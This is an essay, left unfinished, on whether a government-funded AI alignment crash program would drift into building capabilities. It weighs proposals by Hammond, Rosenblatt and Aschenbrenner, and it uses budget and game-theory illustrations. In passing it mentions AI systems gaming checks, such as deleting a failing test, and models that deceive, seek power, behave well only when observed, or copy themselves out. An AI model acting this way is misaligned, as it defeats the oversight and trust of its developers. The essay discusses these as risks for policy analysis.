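# Would a government crash program for AI alignment turn into a capabilities program?

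## What an alignment crash program is, and what drift would mean

AI alignment is research aimed at making artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Some people think this research is moving too slowly for the danger it addresses, and they want a government to fund it on the scale and at the speed of a wartime project. A common objection is that such a program would end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. No government is publicly known to have run one, so most of the evidence is indirect, drawn from proposals, related programs and the history of defense research.

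### Alignment, capabilities and compute

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do. Alignment concerns whether it does what people meant. Suppose a programmer asks a system to fix code that fails a test, and the system deletes the test. The system may be excellent at programming, but it hasn't done what the programmer wanted. Edmon Begoli, the founding director of an AI security center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described a similar worry to The Washington Times (2024). He is concerned about a system "so good at doing what it does, it can hurt us because it's misaligned", rather than a great mind intent on killing people.

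A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached so far, so the label moves to new models as developers build stronger ones. Building one takes a lot of training compute, the computation used to fit a model to its data. (Running the finished model takes separate computation, called inference compute.) Developers spend heavily on training because of regularities called scaling laws. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay on AI policy, briefly explains that as data, compute and model size go up, the model's cross-entropy loss goes down. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69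 on that token, and a probability of nine tenths gives 0.11.

Capabilities researchers can track their progress by loss, which falls when the work goes well, but alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent. Each further reduction in loss does take exponentially more resources, and a lower loss does not translate directly into any particular skill.

A crash program is a large, urgent research effort that a state funds and directs centrally. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye writes that private firms did much of the work on uranium enrichment for the Manhattan Project and on the lunar module for the Apollo program. The government planned, scheduled and coordinated that work, and seldom bought off-the-shelf components. An alignment crash program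 would put the same kind of effort into alignment research. Its sponsor, the government body that pays for it, would also have the power to change its goals.

The economist Samuel Hammond and the entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt have made similar proposals. Calls for a crash program on AI risks don't always focus on alignment, though. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, asks government to fund "a crash project of research on mitigating the threats", by which he mostly means near-term social harms such as disinformation and fraud.

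### The 2024 call for an AGI program

The best-known official call for a Manhattan Project in AI was aimed at capabilities rather than alignment. It came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the national-security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners define as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. All twelve members voted for the report.

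The recommendation contains two specific measures and no safety or alignment goal. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the top national priority rating in US defense purchasing. In practice, according to Hyperdimensional, the government would get first access to every processor that the chipmaker Nvidia sells, to capacity in existing data centers and to electrical transformers, though it could not seize private property.

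The commissioners cited the race with China as their reason. Michael Kuiken, one of them, said at a hearing that if the Chinese government reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times). Asked how a program would work, he told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", with the details left to the executive branch.

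The Commission's program would succeed if the United States got AGI before China did, while an alignment program would succeed when people had good grounds to trust powerful systems to do what was intended. The alignment program's staff might even conclude that nobody should build a certain system yet. But the two programs could use nearly identical means: long contracts with the same few companies, and first claim on the same chips and data centers. This overlap gives the objection much of its force, because a sponsor who wanted to turn an alignment program into a race for AGI would already have most of what the Commission asked for.

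The Commission's proposal also lacked detail. The Hyperdimensional essay notes that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the roughly 800-page report, and its writer suspects the proposal was a trial balloon. An alignment program would also face several of the questions he finds unanswered: who chooses between the technical approaches of rival companies, whether the many foreign citizens who work at those companies may take part, and who gets access to the result.

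### What exists in late 2026

No public announcement of an alignment crash program had come to light by early December 2026. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence against a classified program, but governments and legislators were publicly proposing other things.

The largest recent U.S. government AI effort is the Genesis Mission, to which federal agencies committed over $5 billion in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, describes it as an Energy Department program that uses AI to speed up research across 278 projects. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, adds that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, so a new program would have to compete for money. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) also called for work on capability. Its first recommendation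 on Chinese AI, "Build the American Alternative", is for a competitive American open-weight model, one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone may download. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November, with 30 recommendations according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The topics listed for the report include the "AI tech stack" but not alignment.

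Politicians who fear AI have mostly asked for restraint. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) covers a Senate speech of 2 December in which Bernie Sanders promoted his bill to ban superintelligent systems and pause other advanced work until new safety rules are in place. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, listed what the Congress elected in November 2026 could do immediately, including whistleblower protection, export controls, hearings and more money for the likely federal regulator. He also wants the race slowed so that companies can improve their own alignment techniques, which would leave the companies doing the research.

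Britain comes closer to a crash program. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* reports an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and does safety research, though the largest share of the package goes to biosafety. Britain's Alignment Project also funds research on alignment itself, but it does so through grants, without the central direction of a wartime program. If the United States does start a program, it may do so through the Super Intelligence Force, for which President Trump named a head in October 2026.

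The most careful estimate of how likely the US government is to take a much larger role in AI development comes from a forecasting workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) asked them about AIR-10, a system that speeds up the algorithmic research of leading AI teams tenfold. Participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire AIR-10, assuming it was first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when development started and stopped, and received the finished model to use as it chose.

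The average answer was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. Experts gave 40% and forecasters 28%. The most likely form was a consortium of several laboratories (14%), ahead of a contract with a single company (9%). If the government led, participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% on average. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives a roughly 16% chance that a defense or intelligence project builds the first AIR-10.

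These numbers deserve only modest weight. Eleven people produced them in three hours, and discussion barely changed their forecasts, since the first ones on the main question predicted the final ones with an R² of 0.9. The historical cases the organizers supplied were also of limited help, because the government had led 78% of the megaprojects among them but only 23% of past AI developments. Laye's article says the exercise "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, which is hard to square with a one-in-three estimate. The question was also about building powerful AI, not funding alignment research. Still, Anderson-Samways and Delaney give a reason to take the sponsor's identity seriously, because informed people see almost even odds that a large government AI project would answer to the military or intelligence agencies.

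### Four kinds of drift

Mission drift is a lasting shift in a program's work or purpose away from what it was founded to do. People who warn that an alignment program would "become" a capabilities program may mean any of four different processes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Capability spillover is a gain in capabilities that results from honest alignment work. For example, researchers might find a reliable way to check whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. Developers could then reward a model during training for passing the check, and the next model would reason better. Nobody would have broken a rule or changed a goal, so spillover is drift only in the loose sense that the work's effects depart from the program's purpose. An observer would see a method from the program used to train a commercial or military model, and a measured improvement in that model's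 capabilities.

A plainer form of drift is reallocation, in which money, staff or compute moves from alignment to capabilities work without any change to the charter that sets out what the program may do. For example, a director who is behind on a large training run might borrow processors from the alignment teams for a month and end up keeping them for a year. The program's accounts would show alignment experiments getting a smaller share of computing hours.

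A program's goal can be redefined while its budget lines stay the same. Alignment is open to this because its meaning is unsettled. Byrd even writes that "we can't even define what alignment would mean". A defense sponsor could decide in good faith that an aligned system is one that reliably carries out its operators' orders. That reading has some basis, since alignment does involve doing what users intend, but under it a drone that hits more of its targets would count as alignment progress. This kind of drift would show up in the program's criteria for success. If mission completion rates replace tests for deception in successive contracts or annual reviews, the goal has changed.

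Transfer means that another agency or a company gets to use something the program owns, such as a data center or a strong model that researchers trained for their experiments. The alignment staff might continue their work undisturbed while the new user runs the model for a purpose the staff never studied. A sign of transfer would be a new party holding the model's weights or controlling time in the data center.

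### Drift and net harm

None of these processes shows by itself that a program has made things worse. A simple test separates the two questions: the program helps if the alignment progress it adds exceeds the capability progress it adds, beyond what would have happened anyway. If A stands for alignment progress and C for capability progress, then

ΔA = A(with the program) − A(without it)

ΔC = C(with the program) − C(without it)

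and the program helps when ΔA is greater than ΔC.

ΔC and ΔA are measured against a world without the program, and private companies already train frontier models. If a program drifts into training a model that one of them would have finished in the same month, ΔC is close to zero, and the main loss is the alignment research that its staff did not do. If priority access to chips lets the program train that model a year before any company could, ΔC is large. A program could even push ΔC below zero by hiring engineers away from companies that would have used them to build stronger systems. But alignment researchers who leave a company for the program may only continue what they were doing, in which case ΔA is smaller than the size of its payroll would lead one to expect.

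A program can also fail the test through spillover alone, without any change of purpose, and how badly it fails depends on when the spillover happens. If a method from the program brought AIR-10 forward by six months, and the tenfold speed held, leading teams would get through about five years' worth of algorithmic research in that half-year. Bringing a much weaker system forward by six months would not have that effect.

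Nobody can do the subtraction this test calls for. Capability progress has several partial measures, such as loss, benchmark scores and the speed of research. Alignment progress has no agreed scale, and even with a good scale for each, we would have no way to convert one into the other. The test therefore only helps organize the argument. Someone who predicts harm has to name a capability that the world would not otherwise have had by that date, and someone who defends the program has to name an alignment result that would not otherwise have arrived. Budget records or contracts that reveal drift only partly support the critic's case, because they don't show what the companies would have built in the meantime without the program.

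## The case that drift is the likely outcome

People who expect an alignment program to drift don't usually try to weigh alignment progress against capability progress. They reason from what the program would need and who would pay for it. No single author sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from several of them, and with the ownership step made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. Useful alignment research needs capable models.
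2. A program that needs capable models will come to own them, along with the hardware and engineers to train more.
3. The sponsor decides what the program does with what it owns.
4. The sponsor will probably be a national-security body, and such bodies want capability.
5. Defense research programs have drifted towards their sponsors' wants before.
6. So a program founded for alignment will probably end up serving capabilities.

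This argument relies mostly on prediction rather than deduction. If a program owns the means to build stronger models, and a sponsor who wants stronger models decides how to use them, it follows that the sponsor could turn the program toward capabilities and would have a reason to. Concluding that the sponsor will do so requires predicting that no statute, inspector, rival faction in the same government or anything else will prevent it. The claim about past programs supports that prediction only as far as those programs resemble this one.

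The claim that the sponsor decides comes closest to being true by definition, but Congress can attach conditions to funding, and using a formal power may hurt the sponsor.

The conclusion that drift is probable is also a strong claim, because it requires four predictions to all be true: that the research needs frontier models, that the program will own some, that the sponsor will prefer capability, and that nothing will stop it. If the four were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 84% for the conclusion to reach 50%. At 70% each, the conclusion would have a probability of only 24%. The forecasting workshop put the chance of military or intelligence control at only 46%, even for projects to build powerful AI. Multiplying somewhat understates the danger, because a civilian sponsor might want capability for economic reasons, a sponsor who wants it badly will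 push harder against any restraint, and drift could also happen by another route.

### Landau-Taylor's prediction

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the bluntest forecast in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He writes about activists who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and lobby governments to slow its development. If they convince the US government that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, he expects the government to "drive research and development for military purposes", as he thinks it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. He also expects safety-minded researchers to take jobs in military laboratories that work openly towards AGI, while still talking about safety.

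His evidence is mostly the history of private AI companies. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event of the Singularity Institute, a group that warned about AI. Arguments about the danger of machine intelligence inspired the founders of OpenAI, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, gave the company $30 million. Anthropic's founders cited alignment ideas when they left OpenAI to start a competitor. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their warnings might speed up the research they feared, and that both thought this entirely plausible.

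This is decent evidence that warnings about a technology can attract people who want to build it, but weaker evidence about drift, because these companies set out to build AI from the start and none began as an alignment program. Landau-Taylor also asserts the hundred-year pattern in government without going through any cases. His target is lobbying for regulation, so he says little about what would happen if a government paid for alignment research directly. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and his forecast depends only on officials believing that AI is powerful, not on the technology being dangerous.

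He also writes that activists first called their cause "AI safety", that people with smaller concerns took over the name, and that the same thing then happened to "AI alignment". Some readers dispute this history. If it is even roughly right, a charter that commits a program to "alignment" relies on a word whose meaning outsiders have already changed once, and a sponsor could change it again.

The military prediction met resistance in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, which criticizes many people who write on that forum. One commenter thought that military officials might handle the subject better than software entrepreneurs have, because they are used to thinking about adversaries, they don't share the habit of moving fast and breaking things, and fewer of them think it would be good for machines to replace humans. He conceded that the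 outcome wasn't obvious either way. His point has some force, since an officer trained to worry about infiltrators may find it easy to imagine a model that hides its intentions. But a sponsor who is wary of a treacherous system won't necessarily be patient with research that produces no system.

### What the anti-racing papers add

Three papers describe the pressure on a sponsor more fully, but all of them cover projects to build AGI or superintelligence, not programs founded for alignment. Applying them to an alignment program requires inferring that its sponsor would come to see itself as in the same race.

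In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as advocates of a race believe. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the winner, partly because competition gives states an incentive to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. In an alignment program, such a move would be drift by reallocation.

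They also give an example with an implication for alignment research that they don't discuss. In their example, a state on the verge of superintelligence thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the system, and so a 10% chance of a catastrophe. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it counts as equally bad. A state that puts its own survival first will build. If the same state had started with a 30% estimate of losing control, it would have waited, because 30% is worse than 20%. If an alignment program then lowered the estimate to 10%, the state would go ahead. Successful alignment research could therefore set off a push for capability even if no alignment money were diverted. If the new estimate is accurate, the state has halved its risk, from 20% to 10%. But if the research has only made officials overconfident, it has led them into a danger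 they would otherwise have avoided.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more concerned with what a race does to safety research. They use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an actor has a capability frontier (the most capable AI it has developed or deployed) and a safety range (the level of capability it can handle safely). The actor uses tests and forecasts to detect when the frontier is about to leave the safety range. It must then be able to stop, which is hard in a race. Much of alignment research consists of such tests, which lose most of their value if the actor continues despite a warning. An alignment program with a racing sponsor could therefore do excellent research, follow its charter and still achieve very little.

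Speed does harm of its own. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Let r be the rate of safety progress per month and t the number of months that a level lasts. Researchers then make r × t of progress before the next level arrives. If a crash program multiplies the rate by m, but its existence also speeds up everyone's development by a factor of k, the progress at each level becomes

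(m ÷ k) × r × t

and the program leaves the world better prepared only if m is greater than k. A program that tripled the rate of safety research while doubling the speed of development would still come out ahead, with 1.5 times the original progress at each level. If it quadrupled the speed of development, the figure would fall to 0.75. This extension of their reasoning is crude, because more capable models may themselves help with alignment research and so raise r. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that argument among the supports for racing. Their answer is that fierce competition would draw the labor of AI systems, like that of people, towards capabilities.

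Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come closest to describing drift as a process. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. They think the US government is likely to pursue a national project to build AI far smarter than human experts, which they consider too dangerous to attempt. They expect the government to start with milder steps, such as better security at AI companies and money for computing infrastructure. They raise, as a question for research, the possibility that a public-private partnership could begin with the aim of preserving an American lead, then become a full national project once the government wants decisive superiority.

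Their account also gives a reason to doubt that drift runs only towards capabilities. Concentrating the country's frontier development in one project would make that work easier to slow or stop, since fewer developers would have to agree. Barnett and Scher would like such a project to become an effort to enforce an international halt, though they note that its leaders might have to give up power. A frightened sponsor can also turn a capabilities program towards alignment.

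### An illustration: five budget years

The following program and all its figures are invented. Congress gives the Defense Department money for research on making advanced AI reliably do what its operators intend. Everyone involved takes that purpose seriously.

In the first year the program has more money than it can spend on people, because few researchers have the right experience. It makes grants, rents access to company models and spends most of what is left on processors to avoid returning the money. In the second year the companies cite trade secrets and refuse to let the staff inspect their newest models or watch them being trained. The director decides that the program must train its own model, which will be a generation behind the frontier but whose training researchers can study to see how its goals form.

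By the third year the companies have newer models, and reviewers ask whether results from the program's old one still apply. The concern is reasonable, so the director approves a much larger training run. In the fourth year the sponsor receives a report of rapid Chinese progress. The program's model is now the best one on a secure government network, and the sponsor asks to use it for cyber defense. The director agrees, partly because real use will expose failures that laboratory tests miss. The annual review begins to include how well the model defends networks.

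Suppose money is tight in the program's fifth year. The sponsor cuts the group that studies deception, which has published papers, rather than the group that maintains a model two agencies use every day.

| Year | Budget | Share spent on alignment | Alignment spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 90% | $1.8 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | 65% | $2.6 billion |
| 3 | $7 billion | 40% | $2.8 billion |
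| 4 | $9 billion | 30% | $2.7 billion |
| 5 | $9 billion | 20% | $1.8 billion |

Alignment spending grows until the third year, so a director could truthfully tell Congress that the program was doing more alignment research than ever, even as alignment's share of the budget fell by more than half. By the end, reallocation, redefinition and transfer have all happened without anyone acting in bad faith.

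The story shows how drift could happen, but it doesn't show that drift is likely. Each event favors drift because the example was designed that way. A real program would also face events that work against it, such as a serious accident with its own model or a new committee chair who asks for the alignment results.

The story doesn't show net harm either. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that a government could speed up alignment much more than capabilities, because the world spent only about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and about $200 billion on capabilities. These are rough figures from early 2025, and company spending has grown since. Taken at face value, they mean that in its fifth year, even after drifting, the imaginary program still spends 18 times as much on alignment as the whole world did, while its other $7.2 billion adds under 4% to capabilities spending.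 Dollars don't translate directly into progress, and a new field can't quickly put 18 times its budget to good use. The $7.2 billion could also advance capabilities by more than its share of spending if it came with priority access to scarce chips. Still, anyone who thinks drift alone condemns the program has to explain why a small percentage increase in capabilities spending would outweigh such a large increase in alignment spending.

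### Access without ownership

In the illustration, nearly everything follows from the decision in the second year to train a model. The numbered argument is weakest at the same step, because a program can need capable models without building them, just as a hospital can need electricity without running a power station.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why alignment research might depend on frontier AI. Results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need strong ones to study, and strong models may be able to do alignment research themselves. A program could meet both needs with somebody else's model if it had enough access. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests company models. An American program could ask for more access, including to the weights on secure machines and to copies saved at different stages of training, and Congress could require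 companies to provide it.

The word "capable" also changes meaning during the argument. In the premise, it describes a model strong enough to show the failure researchers want to study, which may be well short of the frontier. In the conclusion, it has to describe something companies don't already have, because otherwise the program would add little to the world's capabilities. The argument also relies on an assumption about how quickly research on older models goes out of date, which is an empirical question.

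Borrowed access has drawbacks. Companies might withdraw it or limit which experiments researchers may run, and a team studying how a model acquires a bad goal will sometimes need to vary the training itself. Existing proposals also lean towards ownership. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, Samuel Hammond proposes that leading companies help the government build its own secure data centers. These would remove one of the main obstacles to training a frontier model.

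A program without its own models could still drift. Its sponsor could redefine alignment as obedience to operators, and companies could use its findings to make better products. But it would have little to reallocate or hand over, so most of what goes wrong in the illustration couldn't happen. The argument for drift is therefore much stronger for programs that train models than for alignment programs in general.

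### Alignment as the race to win

Some people would rather appeal to a sponsor's competitive instincts than guard against them. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter wondered about "alignment-pilling the US government by framing it as a race to solve alignment". Under this framing, officials would hear that whoever solves alignment first wins, that capabilities don't help without alignment, and that misaligned AI is itself one of the hostile powers. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) made a similar case earlier, and *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, pairs a Manhattan Project for alignment with maintaining American technological leadership.

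The idea is clever because it accepts that sponsors want to win and tries to make alignment the thing they have to win at. Nobody in the discussion answered it directly, but the anti-racing papers contain most of a reply. An aligned system that can't do much gives a state no advantage over its rivals, so a sponsor who believes that the first country with aligned AGI will win has a reason to pursue AGI as well, and to pursue both quickly. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* defines alignment as a guarantee that "our AI will loyally pursue our goals", which is very close to the redefinition that critics fear. A Lawfare commentary makes a related complaint, tracing the belief that AGI will be a "wonder weapon" partly to talk of a Manhattan Project. Describing alignment as a race may encourage the same belief.

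Secrecy is a further problem. If a misaligned Chinese system would endanger Americans too, the United States should want China to have any alignment method that works. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race gives each side a reason to hide important research ideas so competitors can't copy them. A program that presented alignment as the prize in a race would have the same reason to hide its safety results.

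Rivals would also have to guess what the program was really for. Katzke and Futerman model the choice to race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine. China would have to be almost sure that an American alignment program was a cover for an AGI project before racing became its better choice. The payoffs are only illustrative, though. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one in two. A secret program with a large data center and a sponsor who talked about winning could push a rival's estimate of the chance of restraint below that threshold.

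The framing looks more defensible where a government has already decided to build powerful AI. There, it would do little to increase interest in capabilities and might persuade officials to spend more on alignment than they had planned. For a government with no such project, the same argument would also be a reason to start one.

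## The case for building powerful models inside the program

Some supporters of a government alignment program want it to build powerful models. Some argue that researchers should study such models before anyone can sell them, others that better models are part of what alignment research delivers, and others that the state will end up building powerful models anyway.

### Hammond's five functions

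The most detailed proposal of this kind dates from May 2023. Hammond (2023), in *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, argued that companies neglect alignment research because it is a public good. Training a large model costs millions of dollars, and a company has little reason to spend that on a model it can't sell. A government data center has no shareholders to repay, so it could offer free computing to thousands of outside researchers. He gave the project five functions:

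1. Bring the heads of the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and calm the race between them.
2. Draw on the companies' expertise to build government-owned data centers with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks.
3. Compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in those secure facilities.
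4. Let academics and other outside scientists study the insides of large models.
5. Run a cloud platform on which the government can train advanced models for its own needs.

In a longer version for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond proposed putting the companies in a compulsory joint venture under a civilian agency, such as the Energy Department, and sorting their work into three tiers. Green work uses or extends existing models, and companies could continue it freely. Orange work covers models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. A company doing it would disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep its weights private. Red work includes training runs so large that they would be allowed only in a secure government data center. Officials could separate the tiers by the amount of computation in a run, and would lower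 the threshold whenever better methods let a smaller run produce an equally dangerous model.

The red tier restricts companies, but it also includes a program to build models. Hammond wants the government to pay for "models far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some that there is reason to think are dangerous. He argues that this would reveal what such models can do years before companies find them worth building. Researchers could look for deception or power-seeking under secure conditions, and could deliberately train models to misbehave, which he considers too risky for a private company.

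The more the government outspends the market, the earlier researchers can study the kind of models companies will later build. Suppose the effective size of the largest training run, meaning its computation multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows fourfold each year. A run 16 times as large as any company's would then let researchers study what the market will build in two years. Hammond cited $200 million as an upper estimate for GPT-4's training cost and thought several billion dollars would be enough for his project. Sixteen times $200 million is $3.2 billion, so his budget was plausible in 2023.

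He admits that such a run might leap straight to superintelligence, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions. He argues that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, then either we are dead anyway or the project will produce solid evidence that it should be shut down. He overlooks the possibility that a model behaves well whenever it is observed, so that the project's leaders see no reason to stop. He also overlooks the value of time. If a solution to alignment is five years away, a project that builds a dangerous model in three has done great harm, even if a company would have built the same model in six. An air gap makes it harder for a model to copy itself onto the internet, but people will still read its output and act on it.

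Hammond has since distanced himself from part of this. In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 Center for Humane Technology interview, he pointed out that his essay was about AI safety. He called building AI in a secret government data center very dangerous and thought companies would move much faster than the Defense Department. His 2023 plan already relied on companies and a civilian agency, so this isn't a complete reversal. But the plan also included top-secret data centers for the most powerful models yet, so anyone who cites it in favor of government-built models should mention his later doubts.

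### Alignment as a way to better models

Judd Rosenblatt argues in a Las Vegas Review-Journal commentary that the best alignment research increasingly seems to raise capabilities because it makes systems safer and more reliable. This argument doesn't depend on seeing danger early. He wants a government project to fund many neglected, long-shot approaches at once. He also endorses the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for an AI Manhattan Project, and asks for one that "prioritizes capabilities and AI alignment".

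Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and has a name for this effect, the negative alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the ordinary tax as the extra cost of making a system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be developers' time, computing or lost performance. For performance, with the same budget spent on each system, it is

tax = performance of the unaligned system − performance of the aligned system

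If the unaligned system scores 80 on a test and the aligned one scores 75, the alignment tax is 5 points. If the aligned one scores 85, the tax is −5, and even a developer who doesn't care about safety has a reason to align the system.

The main example in AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Developers first used the method for alignment, and the leading companies adopted it because it also made models more useful. The post also cites a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone can think both goals achievable and still expect alignment to hold capabilities back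 somewhat. The post calls the idea of a negative alignment tax fairly speculative and optimistic, and says that robust techniques of this kind don't yet exist.

Even if the effect is real, it may not make the world safer. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* distinguishes how alignment work affects a model's usefulness from how much harder it is to build a safe transformative system than a dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous system is five years away and a safe one eight. If a new alignment method makes all models better and brings both forward by a year, the alignment tax is negative, but the dangerous system still arrives three years before the safe one. The method helps only if it shortens that gap. AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that it values techniques powerful enough to move the world towards safe systems, not just any capability gain from alignment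 research.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* openly states the argument's political purpose. After Vice President JD Vance turned attention from AI safety to AI opportunity at a summit in Paris, the company worried that officials would hear "alignment" and think of delay. It compares alignment to the F-16, a fighter whose designers insisted on low weight and agility. Military leaders first dismissed the idea as naive, but air forces around the world bought the plane because it fought well. AE Studio wants research funding modeled on that of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and preferential contracts for companies that use the best alignment methods. It also suggests that data centers on federal land reserve some of their computing for "capability-friendly alignment R&D".

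Choosing projects for being capability-friendly would be a bad funding rule, because it would favor research that improves products over work that might only show that a model isn't safe to use. The F-16 comparison has a similar weakness, because pilots could see which plane won a mock dogfight, but a well-hidden alignment failure might look like good performance for years.

Rosenblatt's argument also fits badly with Hammond's. If an alignment method makes products better, companies already have a reason to pay for it, so public money does the most good where the alignment tax is positive. Hammond's example is that companies aren't rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that are easier to interpret but perform worse. AE Studio's best answer is that companies and mainstream funders overlook unorthodox ideas that will usually fail, even if a few would be very valuable. This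 justifies funding many small, speculative projects, but not necessarily a frontier model.

AE Studio has a stake in the outcome. A notice that Mike Vaiana posted on LessWrong describes a government-funded program in which the company pairs alignment researchers with its engineers for two-week projects. Officials should know that the argument comes from a potential contractor, though that doesn't make it wrong.

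### Aschenbrenner's lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a much larger project. In *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He says his main claim is descriptive, though he also calls a government project the only sane option.

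The Project's main purpose would be to build superintelligence ahead of authoritarian rivals, but a comfortable lead would also give researchers time to work on alignment. Aschenbrenner thinks competing companies will struggle to slow down, while a merged project could "spend some of our lead" on safety. Suppose two American companies are a month apart and both are about a year ahead of China. The leader can pause for only a month before the other catches up. If they merge, they can pause for nearly a year. Theft of the weights would wipe out that lead, and he thinks the need for security is almost enough by itself to require a government project.

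Whether this helps alignment depends on how willing the project's leaders are to use up their lead. Aschenbrenner imagines them considering a three-month delay because their alignment measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. He doesn't say what they would choose, and he isn't confident that the government would handle such decisions competently. If leaders never feel far enough ahead to pause, the merger makes the danger arrive sooner without helping alignment.

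Aschenbrenner's forecast is also open to dispute. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about rapid progress and military value plausible, but argues that they do not necessarily lead to a government takeover. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reports a warning from Schmidt and two co-authors that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire. If Aschenbrenner is right, though, there is a strong argument for building models inside an alignment program. The state would build powerful models whatever alignment researchers wanted, and those who stayed outside might never get to study the models that mattered most.

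### Hiring capability researchers away

An older proposal would use a large program to slow capabilities down. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* describes an institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers and as much computing power as the top AI companies. The institute would hire away those companies' best capability researchers by offering competitive pay and autonomy.

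The delay would probably be short. Suppose 2,000 people do most of the work that advances frontier AI, and the institute hires 200 of them. If progress is proportional to staff, it slows by 10%. If the companies then need six months to find equally good replacements, they lose about 18 days of progress. The replacements may be worse, which would lengthen the delay. But the remaining researchers would have more computing power each, and higher pay across the field would attract newcomers, which would both shorten it.

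A deeper problem is that the proposal gives leading capability researchers industrial-scale computing and the autonomy to choose their own work. Some would take up alignment in earnest, but others would probably keep working on capabilities. To slow capabilities, the institute's managers would have to limit the autonomy that was supposed to attract these researchers. A reader who had pitched a similar idea passed on a warning that the Manhattan Project may be the wrong model because people associate it so closely with offensive weapons.

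### What $5 billion could change

Many supporters of a program that builds models could also argue more simply that it would be too small to matter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, close to earlier counts of roughly $725 billion. An alignment budget of $5 billion a year would equal 0.7% of that total, or about two and a half days of the four companies' spending.

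The effect on the frontier depends on how the program uses the money. If the effective size of the largest run grows fourfold each year, and a program multiplies that size by f, it brings the frontier forward by

log f ÷ log 4 years

Except for the $5 billion as a share of capital spending, the inputs in this table are invented for illustration.

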